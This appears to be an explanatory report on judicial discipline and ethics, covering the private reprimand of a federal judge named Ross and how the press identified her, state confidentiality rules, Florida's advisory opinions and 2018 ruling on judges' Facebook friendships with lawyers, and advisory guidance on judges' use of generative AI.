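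In December the special committee found that Ross had committed misconduct in three ways. The first was the affair, which lasted about two years. The officer was a senior member of a police department that had many cases in Ross's district, yet she did not tell her colleagues or the parties about him. She had not presided over any case in which he or the department was a party or witness, but the special committee attributed this to "happenstance". It also thought the secret had exposed her to blackmail.

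Ross had also attended a district attorney's campaign event. She went to see former colleagues and did not give a speech or donate, but the federal code forbids judges from attending events that a candidate sponsors. Finally, by making false statements, she failed to cooperate with the inquiry and to report her own misconduct. Her retraction did not excuse the statements, because by then she very probably knew that the truth had come out or soon would. The special committee did not find misconduct in how she treated or supervised her staff.

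The council adopted these findings on 11 February 2026 and reprimanded Ross privately. She agreed not to contest the penalty, to apologise in writing to the six clerks, to give up any future turn as chief judge of her court, and to stay off the Judicial Conference's committees indefinitely.

The special committee had considered a public reprimand and gave three reasons for not recommending one. Ross had corrected her false statements and was candid afterwards. She was unlikely to repeat the misconduct, because she had ended the affair and promised to avoid partisan events. Her service had otherwise been "exemplary". These are reasons for leniency, but they don't explain why people with cases before Ross should not know about the findings.

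The national committee reviewed the order automatically, because a case opened by a chief judge has no complainant who can appeal. It found the penalty proportionate and affirmed it on 22 May. Diane Wood, a former chief judge of the Seventh Circuit, defended the outcome in Bloomberg Law's *In Judge Ross Case, Council Balances on Constitutional Tightrope* (2026). She argued that the judges had to decide what would most likely end the behaviour for good, and whether Ross's remorse was genuine. Wood wrote that others might have decided differently, but she saw no reason to doubt the integrity of the decision.

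### How the anonymity failed

The published findings contained enough detail to identify Ross. Bloomberg Law's *Eleanor Ross Is US Judge Reprimanded for Sex in Chambers* (2026), which appeared six days after the national committee's decision, relied on an unnamed source and also matched the details to public records. According to the findings, the judge had once worked for a district attorney's office, and she had attended a district attorney's primary victory party and held a criminal hearing the next morning. Ross was the only active trial judge in the circuit whose former office had a contested primary at the right time, and an archived copy of her calendar listed the hearing.

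The next day, the Justice Department asked Ross to withdraw from its lawsuit over Georgia's voter rolls. It argued that her attendance at the party for Fani Willis, the district attorney who prosecuted Donald Trump over the 2020 election, created an appearance of bias (Bloomberg Law, *DOJ Wants Reprimanded Judge Recused in Georgia Voter Rolls Case*, 2026). Ross withdrew on 15 June "based on the unique facts of this case" (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Ross Recuses From DOJ's Georgia Voter Roll Lawsuit*, 2026).

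She refused other requests to recuse herself. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Federal judge won't recuse in UPS race bias case amid misconduct inquiry* (2026) describes two, one in an employment case against UPS and one from a man charged with defrauding a pandemic relief programme.

*Impeachment sought against federal judge over alleged sex in chambers* (Brumback, 2026) reported that by 9 June two Republican congressmen from Georgia, Clay Fuller and Andrew Clyde, had filed resolutions to impeach Ross. The House Judiciary Committee decides whether to take them up. On 1 September its chairman, Jim Jordan, and two other Republicans sent Pryor a list of questions and asked for answers within two weeks. According to *House Republicans press for details on investigation of Atlanta federal judge* (Manins, 2026), they asked why "severe" misconduct had led to a private penalty, whether any judge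 in the circuit had favoured a stronger one, and whether the circuit had investigated how the party might have influenced Ross's cases.

### The apology letters and the unnamed investigators

The council's order gave Ross mixed guidance on her apologies. She had asked to word them vaguely so that nobody could use them against her. In a passage quoted by the legal news site Above the Law, the special committee recommended letters that would not risk "undue embarrassment" to her or the judiciary. But the order also required each letter to make clear what sexual misconduct she was apologising for.

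Ross sent three-sentence letters. On 8 June four of the clerks told the council that the letters did not comply with the order. Pryor asked her to respond and hinted at heavier discipline. She sent new letters on 11 June, and he told her the same day that he would take no further action.

In *Chief Judge Pryor's Non-Order in the Eleanor Ross Judicial Misconduct Proceedings*, the law professor Arthur Hellman raised seven objections, three of them about Pryor acting without the council. Under the 1980 Act only the council can impose sanctions, so Hellman argued that only the council could decide whether Ross deserved a second chance and whether the new letters were good enough. Pryor's letters also officially confirmed Ross's identity for the first time, although the council had apparently never reconsidered its decision to withhold it. And Pryor ended the matter with a letter instead of a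 formal order, which would have triggered automatic review by the council.

Hellman also objected that the court's website posted Pryor's letter without Ross's new apology. He thought she should also have apologised to her fellow judges, as a First Circuit judge did publicly in 2002 for a much smaller breach. He doubted the claim of "exemplary service", because the special committee itself was troubled by Ross's admitted lack of engagement in civil cases. Clerks later told The New York Times that they could go weeks without hearing much from her. His last objection concerned a sentence in the new letters in which Ross apologised for a "false accusation" against a clerk. He wrote that a judge who falsely accuses a subordinate to head off an investigation is arguably unfit for office, whatever she says afterwards.

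Pryor's shortcut got the clerks better letters within three days, and a vote of the full council would probably have taken longer. But he could easily have asked the council to approve the result afterwards, which would have met Hellman's main objection. Hellman suggested two ways to reopen the case. Anyone could file a new complaint about the letters and ask for another circuit to handle it, or the national committee could order the council to look again, though no rule expressly allows that.

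The published order also omitted the names of the judges on the special committee. *How Common Is It for Special Committee Members to Not Be Identified?*, Donahue's review for Fix the Court, covers 26 final orders issued since 2015. Sixteen named the investigating judges, and eight of the ten that did not came from the Fifth Circuit. The Ross order was the first since 2021 to leave the names out. Without the names, outsiders cannot check whether an investigator was a close friend of the accused judge, and it is hard to see how omitting them protected the clerk.

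### When confidentiality ends

Private penalties are common in the states too. The California Commission on Judicial Performance's *2025 Complaint Dispositions* (2026) shows that 21 of the commission's 34 penalties in 2025 were private. States differ more over serious cases, in which the judge faces formal charges.

In California, Georgia and South Carolina, a case becomes public once formal charges are filed. The Georgia Judicial Qualifications Commission explains in the commentary to its rules that the emphasis then shifts to "the public's right to know". It adds that, in practice, the commission can no longer protect witnesses' identities, because the accused judge has a right to learn who they are.

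Other states keep the case confidential until the commission has heard the evidence and recommends discipline to the state's highest court. A third group, which includes New York, keeps it confidential until there is a decision to discipline the judge publicly. New York holds its hearings in private, so the public never learns about a judge whom the commission clears. This protects those judges, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the commission was right to clear them. The NCSC counts 36 states in which the hearing on the facts is public.

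Virginia once enforced this secrecy with criminal law. In October 1975 a newspaper, the Virginian-Pilot, accurately reported that the state's commission was investigating a judge, and named him. A grand jury indicted the paper's owner, Landmark Communications, a month later, and a court fined it $500. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Landmark Communications, Inc. v. Virginia* (1978). It held that a state may not criminally punish outsiders for publishing truthful information about a commission's confidential proceedings, and that injury to the reputation of judges or courts did not justify suppressing such speech.

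The ruling is narrow. The newspaper did not dispute that Virginia could keep the proceedings confidential, and the Court did not decide whether a state may punish commission members or witnesses who talk, or people who obtain the information illegally. Confidentiality rules can therefore still bind judges and their staff, but they do little to prevent publication once a reporter has the facts. The council withheld Ross's name, but Bloomberg Law worked it out.

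South Carolina has tried to tell the public more without naming judges. In June 2025 the state's Supreme Court, in *Published Summaries of Dismissed Complaints and Confidential Discipline*, ordered disciplinary staff to publish a summary of every dismissed complaint, with the type of judge, the allegation and the reason for dismissal. They must also summarize every case that ends in a letter of caution, a confidential admonition or a deferred discipline agreement. The justices reasoned that the public needs to know how complaints end to trust the courts.

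In the year to June 2025, South Carolina's judges received thirteen letters of caution and seven confidential admonitions, but the state's supreme court imposed no public discipline, according to Brundrett's *Summaries of judicial ethics complaints released, but secrecy remains*. Brundrett counted 246 summaries of dismissed complaints from the second half of 2025. The state's disciplinary lawyers wrote 214 of them, and in 106 of those cases they had dismissed the complaint because it raised only legal issues or alleged no ethical violation.

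One summary of a private outcome describes a magistrate in a small county who had no support staff. The magistrate had permissible contacts with one side of a case but did not promptly tell the other side, and received only a letter of caution because of the working conditions and about ten years without discipline. Other judges could learn from that summary, but the summaries omit judges' names and counties, so readers cannot tell whether several complaints concern the same person. Five of the dismissals arose from a single family dispute, but the summaries do not indicate whether they all involved one judge.

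Tennessee publishes less than South Carolina. The Tennessee Board of Judicial Conduct's *Quarterly Report* (2026) for April to June 2026 records one private reprimand among 267 closed complaints, but only as a number in a table. South Carolina's summaries are more useful, and they are less likely to identify the judge than the detailed federal findings that exposed Ross. A body that publishes an anonymous account has to choose between explaining its decision well and keeping the judge's identity secret.

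### Protecting complainants

In *Landmark*, the Supreme Court listed the usual reasons for confidentiality. Confidentiality encourages people to complain and testify by protecting them from retaliation, and it protects judges from unfounded complaints. It also makes guilty judges more willing to leave office voluntarily.

Secrecy did little to protect Ross's clerk from retaliation, because Ross seemed to know on the first day who had complained. The judge is the person best placed to harm a clerk's career, and usually has to hear the allegations to answer them. Virginia's old procedure addressed the risk of retaliation more directly by never telling the accused judge who had complained, although a judge with only a few clerks could often guess.

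Confidentiality can still protect a complainant from exposure in court. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Judicial Complaint No. 11-25-90261*, a woman with a pending lawsuit mentioned in a filing that she had complained about the judge. The judge ordered her to put the whole complaint on the public record. He later withdrew the order, and Pryor concluded that the order appeared to breach the confidentiality rules.

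Neither case is a reason to hide the judge's name after a finding of misconduct. A council can name the judge and withhold the clerk's name. This carries some risk, since readers who know the judge can narrow the source to a few people. But Ross's former clerks did not ask for silence. Four challenged her apologies, and clerks spoke to the press. Fear of retaliation keeps many clerks from reporting misconduct, and they may be more willing to take the risk if they see that complaints have consequences.

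### Shielding judges from false charges

The case for secrecy is strongest before anyone has investigated. As South Carolina's summaries show, many complaints, even if true, do not describe misconduct. Publishing the judges' names in these cases would harm honest judges without deterring misconduct or giving litigants a useful warning.

That reason no longer applies once a judge has admitted the facts, as Ross had, but it still applies to allegations that the investigators did not uphold. The published findings included the clerks' account of her civil work, which Ross disputes. Lawyers for the former UPS employee relied on that account to seek her recusal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Atlanta Judge Recusal Sought Over Faulty Handling of Civil Cases* (2026). In the Eleventh Circuit's *Judicial Complaint No. 11-26-90119*, a lawyer cited the reprimand as a reason to investigate her civil rulings.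 Pryor dismissed the complaint because the council had already considered some of the allegations and the rest challenged her rulings or lacked evidence.

It was probably better to publish the allegation, along with Ross's answer and the reason for not calling it misconduct, even though the council could have avoided such motions by leaving the unproven allegations out. The people with civil cases before her had a legitimate interest in knowing whether she had decided those cases herself, and the special committee was troubled by what it heard.

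Litigants also need to know about proven misconduct. Ross was still hearing the voter-roll case a week after the national committee's decision, and she withdrew only after the Justice Department learned her name from the press. A less prominent litigant might never have learned of the misconduct. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Private Ethics Order From The Fifth Circuit With Dissents* (2026), the law professor Josh Blackman proposes that a reprimand must be public whenever a council identifies a clear conflict of interest.

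His other example is more troubling than Ross's case. A trial judge in the Fifth Circuit told a relative confidential information about a corruption investigation. The information reached the target, who tried to obstruct the investigation, and the investigation ended early. The judge promised not to do it again, and the council closed the case without a reprimand. Four of its nineteen members would have published his name, but it stayed secret, so prosecutors who bring him sealed evidence today have no way of knowing that he once disclosed confidential information.

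### Encouraging early settlement

Secrecy can make it easier for a judge to leave office quietly, as dozens did in the early years of California's commission. A quick departure protects future litigants sooner than a long public hearing would. But secrecy also hides the reason for the departure, so other judges learn nothing from it and the public cannot tell whether the commission was too lenient.

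This argument is weaker for federal judges, because a council cannot threaten them with removal, and Ross stayed in office. Blackman believes she would never have consented to a public reprimand, but the council did not need her consent, since she had admitted the main facts. Settlements also do not always depend on secrecy. Claustro and Kreis, the two California judges who settled their cases, both accepted public censure.

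A public reprimand might also deter other judges more effectively. Ross has life tenure and a salary that nobody can cut, so a reprimand could hurt her mainly through embarrassment, and a private one spares her most of that. Other judges can still learn from an anonymous order what the rules forbid. After Ross's experience, they also know that anonymity may not last. Councils could react by publishing shorter accounts, but that would make their work harder for outsiders to check.

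Much of the checking in this case depended on publication. The order, which required the apologies to be specific, became public on 22 May, and within three weeks the clerks had objected to Ross's letters and received better ones. Hellman could question the "exemplary service" because he could read what the special committee had written about her civil cases. Publication also gave politicians material. All three signers of the letter to Pryor were Republicans asking about a judge appointed by a Democratic president. But only the House can impeach a federal judge, so it has a legitimate reason to ask how the council reached its decision.

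## Advice before the act: Florida's opinions on judges' Facebook friends

More than forty states and the federal courts have advisory committees that judges can consult before acting. In November 2009, Florida's committee advised judges not to accept as Facebook friends any lawyers who might appear before them. Committees in other states applied much the same test and disagreed. In 2018, the Florida Supreme Court rejected the reasoning behind the advice.

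### How an advisory committee works

Advisory committees consist mostly of judges. New York's had 26 judges in 2009, according to the New York Advisory Committee on Judicial Ethics' *Opinion 09-06* (2009). Pennsylvania's supreme court set up a newer body, the Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board, in 2022. According to the board's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it has thirteen unpaid members: eleven sitting judges, a retired judge and a lawyer. Judges' associations nominate candidates for most of the seats, and the supreme court chooses among them. A retired magistrate holds the lawyer's seat, so everyone on the board is or was a judge. Such members know how courts work, but they often have to decide how a judge's conduct looks to people who are not judges.

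Judges and candidates for judicial office may ask for an opinion. In California, members of the public may also suggest topics, according to *Formal Opinions* by CJEO, a committee that the state's supreme court appoints. In August, the California Courts' *Judicial Ethics Committee Issues Formal Opinion on Appointing Attorney Spouse* (2026) announced the committee's opinion on whether a judge in a family case may appoint a colleague's husband or wife as the child's lawyer.

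A Pennsylvania judge who wants an opinion has to write down the facts, ask a concise question and cite the rules she has already consulted. She may ask only about her own ongoing or future conduct. The board does not answer hypothetical questions or questions about past or pending lawsuits and disciplinary cases. The California Judges Association, a voluntary body with its own ethics committee, also refuses questions about matters before the state's conduct commission, according to its *Political Activity by Judges* (2026). Without such a limit, an accused judge could ask for a favourable opinion and use it as a defence.

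The Pennsylvania board's staff remove the judge's name, court and county and give the request a number. Three members then answer it, at least one of them from the same level of court as the judge. The full board then reviews their advice and adopts, changes or reverses it. Delaware's Judicial Ethics Advisory Committee conceals the judge's identity in the opinion itself. It addressed *JEAC 2009-1* (2009) to "[Member of Judiciary]" and blacked out the county. The judge had asked whether the civil judges of that county's lowest courts could hear cases in which a former court employee would regularly represent companies and similar bodies.

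Committees reason from the text of the code and from their own earlier opinions, as New York's did for the judge who had drifted apart from a lawyer friend. They often permit one version of a plan and forbid another. In May 2026 a Florida judge involved in a legal dispute over the timing of the judge's retirement asked about giving evidence. According to Abusive Discretion, the committee said the judge could testify at a deposition but could not sign a statement that a lawyer had drafted. Florida's committee can also ask the state's supreme court to amend the code, as it did in the case that led to the Florida Supreme Court's *Code of Judicial Conduct* (2003).

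In 2025 Pennsylvania's board received 295 requests, and 289 of the state's roughly 1,027 judges asked for an opinion. The board answered in about a week on average. Three members can advise by telephone on urgent questions, as long as the judge then puts the question in writing. The most common subject was what judges do outside court, such as charity work, followed by the appearance of impropriety and then disqualification.

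Many committees publish their opinions, but Pennsylvania's board keeps its database behind a password that judges can request. The password makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the board is too lenient with fellow judges.

### What a judge gains by following advice

An advisory opinion does not bind the bodies that discipline judges, and the protection it gives varies by state. Pennsylvania's rules are unusually precise. If a judge follows a written opinion she requested, the disciplinary authorities must give that fact "substantial weight". Since February 2024 this has applied even if the ethics board later reverses advice given by three of its members, provided the judge acted before the reversal. The earlier rule only required the authorities to take her reliance on reversed advice into account, even though judges often act as soon as the three members reply.

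A Pennsylvania judge who follows the general guidance that the board writes for all judges gets less protection, because the authorities "may" consider it but need not. A judge gets no protection from an informal talk with a board member, or from an opinion the board wrote for someone else, even if the facts are identical. Two judges could therefore do the same thing for the same reason and have different defences. But limiting an opinion's protection to the judge it was written for makes judges present their own facts and stops them from searching old opinions for one that seems to fit.

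In most states, the body that advises judges on ethics is separate from the one that disciplines them. The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board, for example, is independent of both the body that investigates judges and the court that tries them. A judge who asks for advice may have to describe conduct that turns out to be a breach, perhaps one already under way, and she would be reluctant to describe it to people who could charge her.

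In Indiana and West Virginia, the same commission advises judges and investigates them. The Indiana Commission on Judicial Qualifications, which privately cautioned Judge Johanningsmeier, also writes advisory opinions. It treats compliance with them as a good-faith effort to follow the code, but warns that a majority of the state's supreme court justices, who make the final decisions on discipline, may not share its views. The West Virginia Judicial Investigation Commission also issues opinions and has retired batches of old ones. A judge in these states has to disclose the facts to the body that might charge her, but she learns directly what that body thinks. Where separate bodies handle advice and discipline, they can disagree, and a judge who followed the advice then needs a rule like Pennsylvania's.

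### Florida's Opinion 2009-20

When Facebook was five years old, Florida's Judicial Ethics Advisory Committee considered whether judges could add lawyers as "friends" on the site if those lawyers might appear before them. When one user accepts another's friend request, each appears on the other's list of friends, which other people can often see.

The committee said no on 17 November 2009. It relied mainly on Canon 2B of Florida's code, under which a judge may not convey the impression that others are "in a special position to influence the judge", or let them convey it. As quoted in *Thinking Ethics*, the committee said the issue was "not whether the lawyer actually is in a position to influence the judge" but whether the Facebook "friend" label gave that impression.

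The state supreme court later reviewed this reasoning in *Law Offices of Herssein and Herssein, P.A., etc. v. United Services Automobile* (2018), where Chief Justice Canady's opinion and a dissent both quote the committee at length. The committee thought that a judge breaches Canon 2B on a social network if the judge has set up a page, the site lets the judge accept or reject friends, and other people can see whom the judge has accepted. An observer can then infer that the judge chose the lawyers on the list and perhaps turned others away.

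The committee considered the impression an observer would get, regardless of the judge's intentions. It noted that many people who look at such pages are not judges and do not know the code or its recusal rules.

A minority of the committee disagreed. *Why Florida's Ban on Judges' "Friending" Lawyers on Facebook Is the Right Call* (Ramasastry, 2009) reports that they thought a Facebook friend was more like "a contact or acquaintance". They believed so many people used these sites that an observer could infer from the label only that two people had some connection.

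Ramasastry, a law professor, sided with the majority, "at least for now". She argued that clients might hire lawyers from the judge's friend list, or press their own lawyers to send the judge a request and see whether it was accepted. She also thought the rule was a small burden on judges, because they could still see their friends in person.

The committee acknowledged that its opinion had no legal force, according to Courthouse News Service. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Judges, lawyers can't be Facebook friends* reported that at least one judge in South Florida still responded by posting a warning to her friends that she might have to remove them.

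### The committee keeps its rule

The opinion prompted more questions, and *Judicial Ethics and Social Networking Sites* (Crowell, 2013) summarizes the answers. In 2010 the committee allowed judges' assistants to accept lawyers as Facebook friends, provided they did so independently and did not mention the judge or the court. It also allowed candidates for judicial office to accept them, because the relevant part of the code did not apply to candidates, so a lawyer could be a candidate's Facebook friend only until the candidate became a judge.

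Two judges then proposed ways around the rule. One wanted to post a notice saying that the judge would accept anyone familiar to the judge, that "friend" did not mean a close relationship, and that nobody on the friends list could influence the judge. The other offered to accept every lawyer who asked. The committee rejected both ideas in March 2010, reasoning that visitors might not read a notice and that lawyers who did not use Facebook would still be missing from the list.

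The second proposal was a good test of the committee's reasoning, because a judge who accepts everyone largely avoids selecting some lawyers and rejecting others. The committee's answer suggests that it worried about any visible list of names. A minority again dissented and asked the committee to withdraw the original opinion. They pointed out that judges may have lawyers as friends, and thought a Facebook connection gave no stronger impression of influence than ordinary socializing.

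The committee did allow pages where the judge had no say over who appeared on them. A judge could keep using a bar association's Facebook page, because the association decided whom to admit. Lawyers could list themselves as "fans" of a judge's election campaign if the campaign did not control who signed up. But *Judges friending lawyers on Facebook and social media* criticized the opinion, arguing that its logic also applied to Twitter followers and even fan pages. The committee later extended its reasoning to LinkedIn, a network for professional contacts, in 2012 and to Twitter in 2013.

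### What other states advised

By early 2013, eight state committees had considered judges' friendships on social networks. All of them let judges join, but they disagreed about whom a judge could accept as a friend. The table is based on Crowell's summaries.

| State and date | May a judge accept lawyers as friends? | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| New York, January 2009 | Yes | Socializing online is not fundamentally different from socializing in person |
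| South Carolina, October 2009 | Yes, for police officers and court staff | They must not discuss court business on the site |
| Florida, November 2009 | No | The visible list suggests special influence |
| Kentucky, January 2010 | Yes | The label alone does not suggest a special relationship |
| California, November 2010 | Sometimes | The judge must disclose the tie and end it when the lawyer has a case before her |
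| Ohio, December 2010 | Yes | Judges may be friends with lawyers offline |
| Oklahoma, July 2011 | No | Public trust is important enough to justify caution |
| Massachusetts, December 2011 | Only if the judge would recuse anyway | Florida's reasoning |

New York's committee compared accepting a friend request to adding a contact to a Rolodex, a desktop card index. But it warned that the online connection could combine with other facts to show a close relationship, and the judge might then have to disclose it or withdraw. Ohio's committee was more concerned with what judges do on the site, and told them not to comment on their cases, discuss a case with only one side, or look at the pages of parties or witnesses.

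A North Carolina judge had recently done something very similar in a custody case. He and one of the lawyers became Facebook friends at the start of the case and exchanged comments about it on the site. He also visited the website of the wife's photography business without telling either side. In April 2009 the state's commission reprimanded him for the private discussion and the research, both of which could have happened without a friends list. Every committee in the table would have condemned this behaviour.

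The California Judges Association's committee gave the most detailed advice. It told judges to consider how personal the page is, how many friends they have on it, how selective they are in accepting them, and how often the lawyer appears in their court. A page for family and a few close colleagues suggests more influence than a page for supporters of a sports team. A judge must withdraw from a case if one of the lawyers is a friend on the more personal kind of page. If the page is the less personal kind, she must remove the lawyer from it while the case lasts. Under this test, a judge who accepts everyone is safer than one who is selective, a distinction Florida's committee refused to make.

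The California opinion allows a judge to have lawyers as Facebook friends, but not while they have a case before her. It can reasonably be classified either way. Crowell puts it with the states that allow such friendships, and Canady lists it with Florida among those that do not.

Oklahoma's committee extended its ban to police officers, social workers and anyone else who might appear in the judge's court. It justified this by calling the situation "fraught with peril". Kentucky's committee had used the same phrase about social networks but reached the opposite conclusion. Massachusetts added that judges should not identify themselves as judges on these sites.

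The American Bar Association published an opinion in February 2013. It advised judges to analyse online relationships the same way as in-person ones, and it did not expect them to search their friend lists for possible conflicts. It left the states to decide whether judges could accept lawyers as online friends.

### What an online "friend" signifies

The committees all judged friendships by the impression a reasonable observer would get, but they disagreed about what that observer knows. Florida's committee imagined someone who sees the word "friend" and a list that the judge approved, and who knows little about judicial ethics. The committees in New York, Kentucky and Ohio imagined someone who knows that people on these sites call almost anyone a friend.

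Ohio's committee and the Florida minority started from the old rule that a judge may have lawyers as friends, and asked whether Facebook made matters worse. The Florida majority thought the important difference was that Facebook publishes the relationship. A few people may see a judge having lunch with a lawyer, but a list of friends stays online for anyone with access to it.

The first of these disagreements is about what ordinary people think when they see a lawyer's name on a judge's page. That is a factual question, which a survey could have helped to answer, and the answer could change. In 2009 many people who saw the word "friend" on a judge's page had little experience of Facebook. By 2018 most had learned how loosely people use the word there. Florida's committee may have been right about observers in 2009 and wrong about them a few years later, a possibility Ramasastry allowed for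 with the words "at least for now."

### The appeal courts disagree

The opinion was only advice, but a court soon gave it legal force. In 2012 Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal decided *Domville v. State*. A criminal defendant had asked for a new judge because his was a Facebook friend of the prosecutor. The court relied on Opinion 2009-20 and held that the judge had to withdraw. It later asked the state's supreme court to settle the question, but that court declined.

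In 2014 another appeal court, the Fifth District, expressed "serious reservations" about *Domville* and called the word "friend" on Facebook "a term of art". The direct conflict came in 2017, in a Miami case where the Herssein law firm was suing an insurer, the United Services Automobile Association, over unpaid legal fees. The firm accused one of the insurer's executives of tampering with a witness. According to the ABA Journal's *Judge shouldn't be booted from case because of Facebook friendship with lawyer*, the executive's lawyer was a Facebook friend and former colleague of the judge, Beatrice Butchko. The firm asked her to step aside, and she refused.

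The Third District upheld her refusal. It reasoned that some people have thousands of Facebook friends, that users often cannot remember everyone they have accepted, and that Facebook's software suggests many of these connections, so a friendship on the site may not reflect any personal contact.

### The Florida Supreme Court's decision

On 15 November 2018, the Florida Supreme Court agreed with the Third District by four votes to three. Canady's majority opinion started with ordinary friendship. Under Florida law, a judge must step aside if the alleged facts would make a reasonably prudent person fear an unfair trial. Florida's courts had long held that friendship with a lawyer or a party is not enough by itself. In a 1956 case, they had applied that rule even to three supreme court justices who were friends of the governor, a party to the lawsuit.

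Ordinary friends range from intimates to casual acquaintances, so calling two people friends does not show how close they are. Facebook friends range even more widely, from intimates to complete strangers. If ordinary friendship does not disqualify a judge, then Facebook friendship, a weaker and vaguer connection, cannot disqualify one either. A closer relationship can still disqualify a judge, as can a Facebook friendship combined with other facts.

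Canady also answered the committee's point that judges choose their Facebook friends and that the choice is public. He argued that people choose their ordinary friends too, and show it by having dinner with them in public or introducing them to others. He wrote that the committee had looked at the public nature of Facebook friendship and missed its "intrinsic nature".

The argument is convincing if one accepts the older rule about ordinary friendship, which none of the justices proposed to overturn. It is less convincing as an account of what observers think, because Canady cites dictionaries and other courts' remarks. A litigant who finds her opponent's lawyer on the judge's page probably hasn't read those sources.

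Justice Pariente, dissenting with two colleagues, called the comparison with ordinary friendship a "false equivalency". Facebook friends can see one another's photographs, opinions and family news almost every day, even if the public cannot, so a lawyer on the judge's friend list may learn things about the judge that the opposing lawyer never sees. She also argued that showing a particular Facebook friendship is close would be difficult and would invade the privacy of both the judge and the lawyer, because a litigant would have to find out whom the judge had accepted as friends and what they had written to each other.

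She preferred a strict rule that judges must withdraw whenever a lawyer in the case is a Facebook friend. In her view, the rule would hardly restrict judges' freedom, and litigants would not need to investigate anything. Judges who wanted to reach the public could use pages that people follow without the judge's approval. She also argued that Butchko had to step aside regardless, because *Domville* was the only binding decision when the firm made its request.

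Justice Labarga cast the fourth vote for the majority but wrote separately to urge judges to leave Facebook, warning that those who keep lawyers as friends there are "inviting problems". He wrote that judges who need the site to stay in touch should at least limit their lists to relatives and real friends. So four of the seven justices, Labarga and the three dissenters, thought it unwise for judges to have lawyers as Facebook friends, even though Labarga and the rest of the majority held that it does not disqualify them. Advice can reasonably be stricter than the law of disqualification, because a judge who follows cautious advice gives up very little, while a strict disqualification rule lets litigants get rid of judges they dislike.

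### What became of the advisory opinion

The court ruled on disqualification, so it did not have to decide whether a judge breaches Canon 2B by accepting a lawyer's friend request. But Canady still wrote that the committee's position "simply cannot be reconciled" with the court's treatment of ordinary friendship, and he endorsed the view of the states that had advised the opposite.

Soon after the decision, Artigliere, Hamilton, Hazouri and colleagues wrote in *Face-Off on Facebook* that the committee's position had been rejected, and complained that nothing had replaced it. Judges knew that a Facebook friendship alone would not disqualify them, but neither the court nor the committee had explained what else would. The paper suggested that Florida's judges use California's four factors in the meantime and disclose any online connection that might trouble a party.

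The committee does not appear to have formally withdrawn Opinion 2009-20. If a Florida judge accepted a lawyer's friend request today, a motion to disqualify her on that ground alone would almost certainly fail, and she would have a strong defence to a complaint before the conduct commission. But a judge who searched the old opinions without knowing about the court's decision would still find advice against accepting the request. West Virginia avoids this problem by listing its retired opinions.

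### Judges' own use of generative AI

A Facebook friend might seem to influence a judge, but generative AI may actually influence a judge who uses it to research or draft a ruling. Michigan and West Virginia issued the first advisory opinions on judges and AI in 2023, according to Gray (2024) of the NCSC.

The State Bar of Michigan's *JI-155* (2023) bases its advice on competence. Michigan's code requires judges to maintain professional competence in the law and in running their courts, and the bar concluded that this now includes understanding AI. It also connected AI to impartiality, because a tool's design or training data might lead it to give weight to factors that the law forbids a judge to consider. A judge who relied on the tool could then be unfair without knowing it.

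The bar cited the rule that judges must not let "family, social, or other relationships" influence their judgment. That rule is a weak basis for the advice, because the drafters probably did not mean relationships with software. The duty to treat everyone fairly, which the bar also cited, supports the advice more directly.

Michigan's bar distinguished between using AI to decide a case and using it to inform a decision. The distinction matters for programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, which some judges consult when they set bail or choose a sentence. A defendant can't cross-examine such a program, so the bar advised courts to put on the record how they reached their conclusions. It also warned that courts may have to reassess an approved tool, because the tool can change as it receives new data.

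West Virginia's opinion is stricter about outcomes. Gray reports that judges there may use AI for research but should "NEVER" use it to decide who wins, because of perceived bias in such programs. Drafting an order with AI is "a gray area" that calls for "extreme caution". The judge should decide first, tell the program the result, and then check the draft as she would check a law clerk's. She remains responsible for the draft and cannot say "AI made me do it", just as she cannot blame a clerk. The advice carries extra weight in West Virginia because the commission that wrote it also investigates judges.

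Deciding first is a simple rule that a judge can follow without knowing how the software works. But the program can still influence her reasoning. If she asks for a summary of the case law and the program leaves out the best precedent for one side, it has affected the result before she decides anything. Writing can also expose a flaw in a decision, because a judge who struggles to justify a ruling may change her mind. If she gives the ruling to a program instead, it will usually produce reasons for it, and she may miss the flaw.

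By 2025 some judges had made the mistakes these opinions warned about. The ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations and misstated case outcomes. A Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge had relied on cases that did not exist. The existing duty of competence covers these failures to check the work.

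State courts have also been more directly involved with AI than they were with Facebook. In Florida, the advisory committee gave its advice on Facebook first, and the state supreme court reviewed it nine years later. On AI, court leaders in several states wrote policies themselves and left the remaining questions to the advisory committees. The New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) announced that state's policy in October 2025. The policy limits judges and staff to approved tools, and the courts told judges to take their ethical questions about AI to the state's advisory committee, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*.

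Pennsylvania followed a similar sequence. The state supreme court's interim policy took effect on 8 December 2025, and two days later the Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board issued general guidance, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The guidance says judges do not have to use AI but must understand it, because lawyers and litigants will use it in their courts. Judges may have to decide, for example, whether a recording is a deepfake. They must also train and supervise their staff, and a human must check everything the software produces.

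The board allowed AI to help with preliminary research and drafting. It said AI must not replace the judge's own decision, including her view of whether a witness is telling the truth, because that would undermine public confidence in the courts. Like the Facebook opinions, this argument depends on what the public thinks. It would weaken if people came to trust AI with such decisions, though a judge would still have a legal duty to decide her own cases.

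Committees have disagreed much less about AI than they did about Facebook. They had a familiar model in the law clerk, who may research and draft but may not decide, and nobody proposed letting AI make a judge's decision. The harder questions are about uses that fall between assisting and deciding, such as asking a program which side has the better argument before reaching a decision. Michigan's distinction between informing and deciding would probably permit that, but West Virginia's commission would probably object.

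The newest guidance is also open to revision. In June 2026 the Rhode Island Supreme Court (2026) approved guidelines on generative AI for lawyers and judges. The guidelines do not have the force of law, and the court expects to keep revising them. Pennsylvania's board likewise warned that its guidance would change with the technology. Because the Pennsylvania guidance is general, a judge who wants the stronger protection still has to request an opinion on her own plan for using AI.

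## What complaint statistics for 2025 show

The complaints against Judges Boasberg, Newman and Ross made the news, but most complaints against judges appear only in annual statistics. Those statistics can look alarming because at least 98 percent of complaints end without discipline.

### Four systems in 2025

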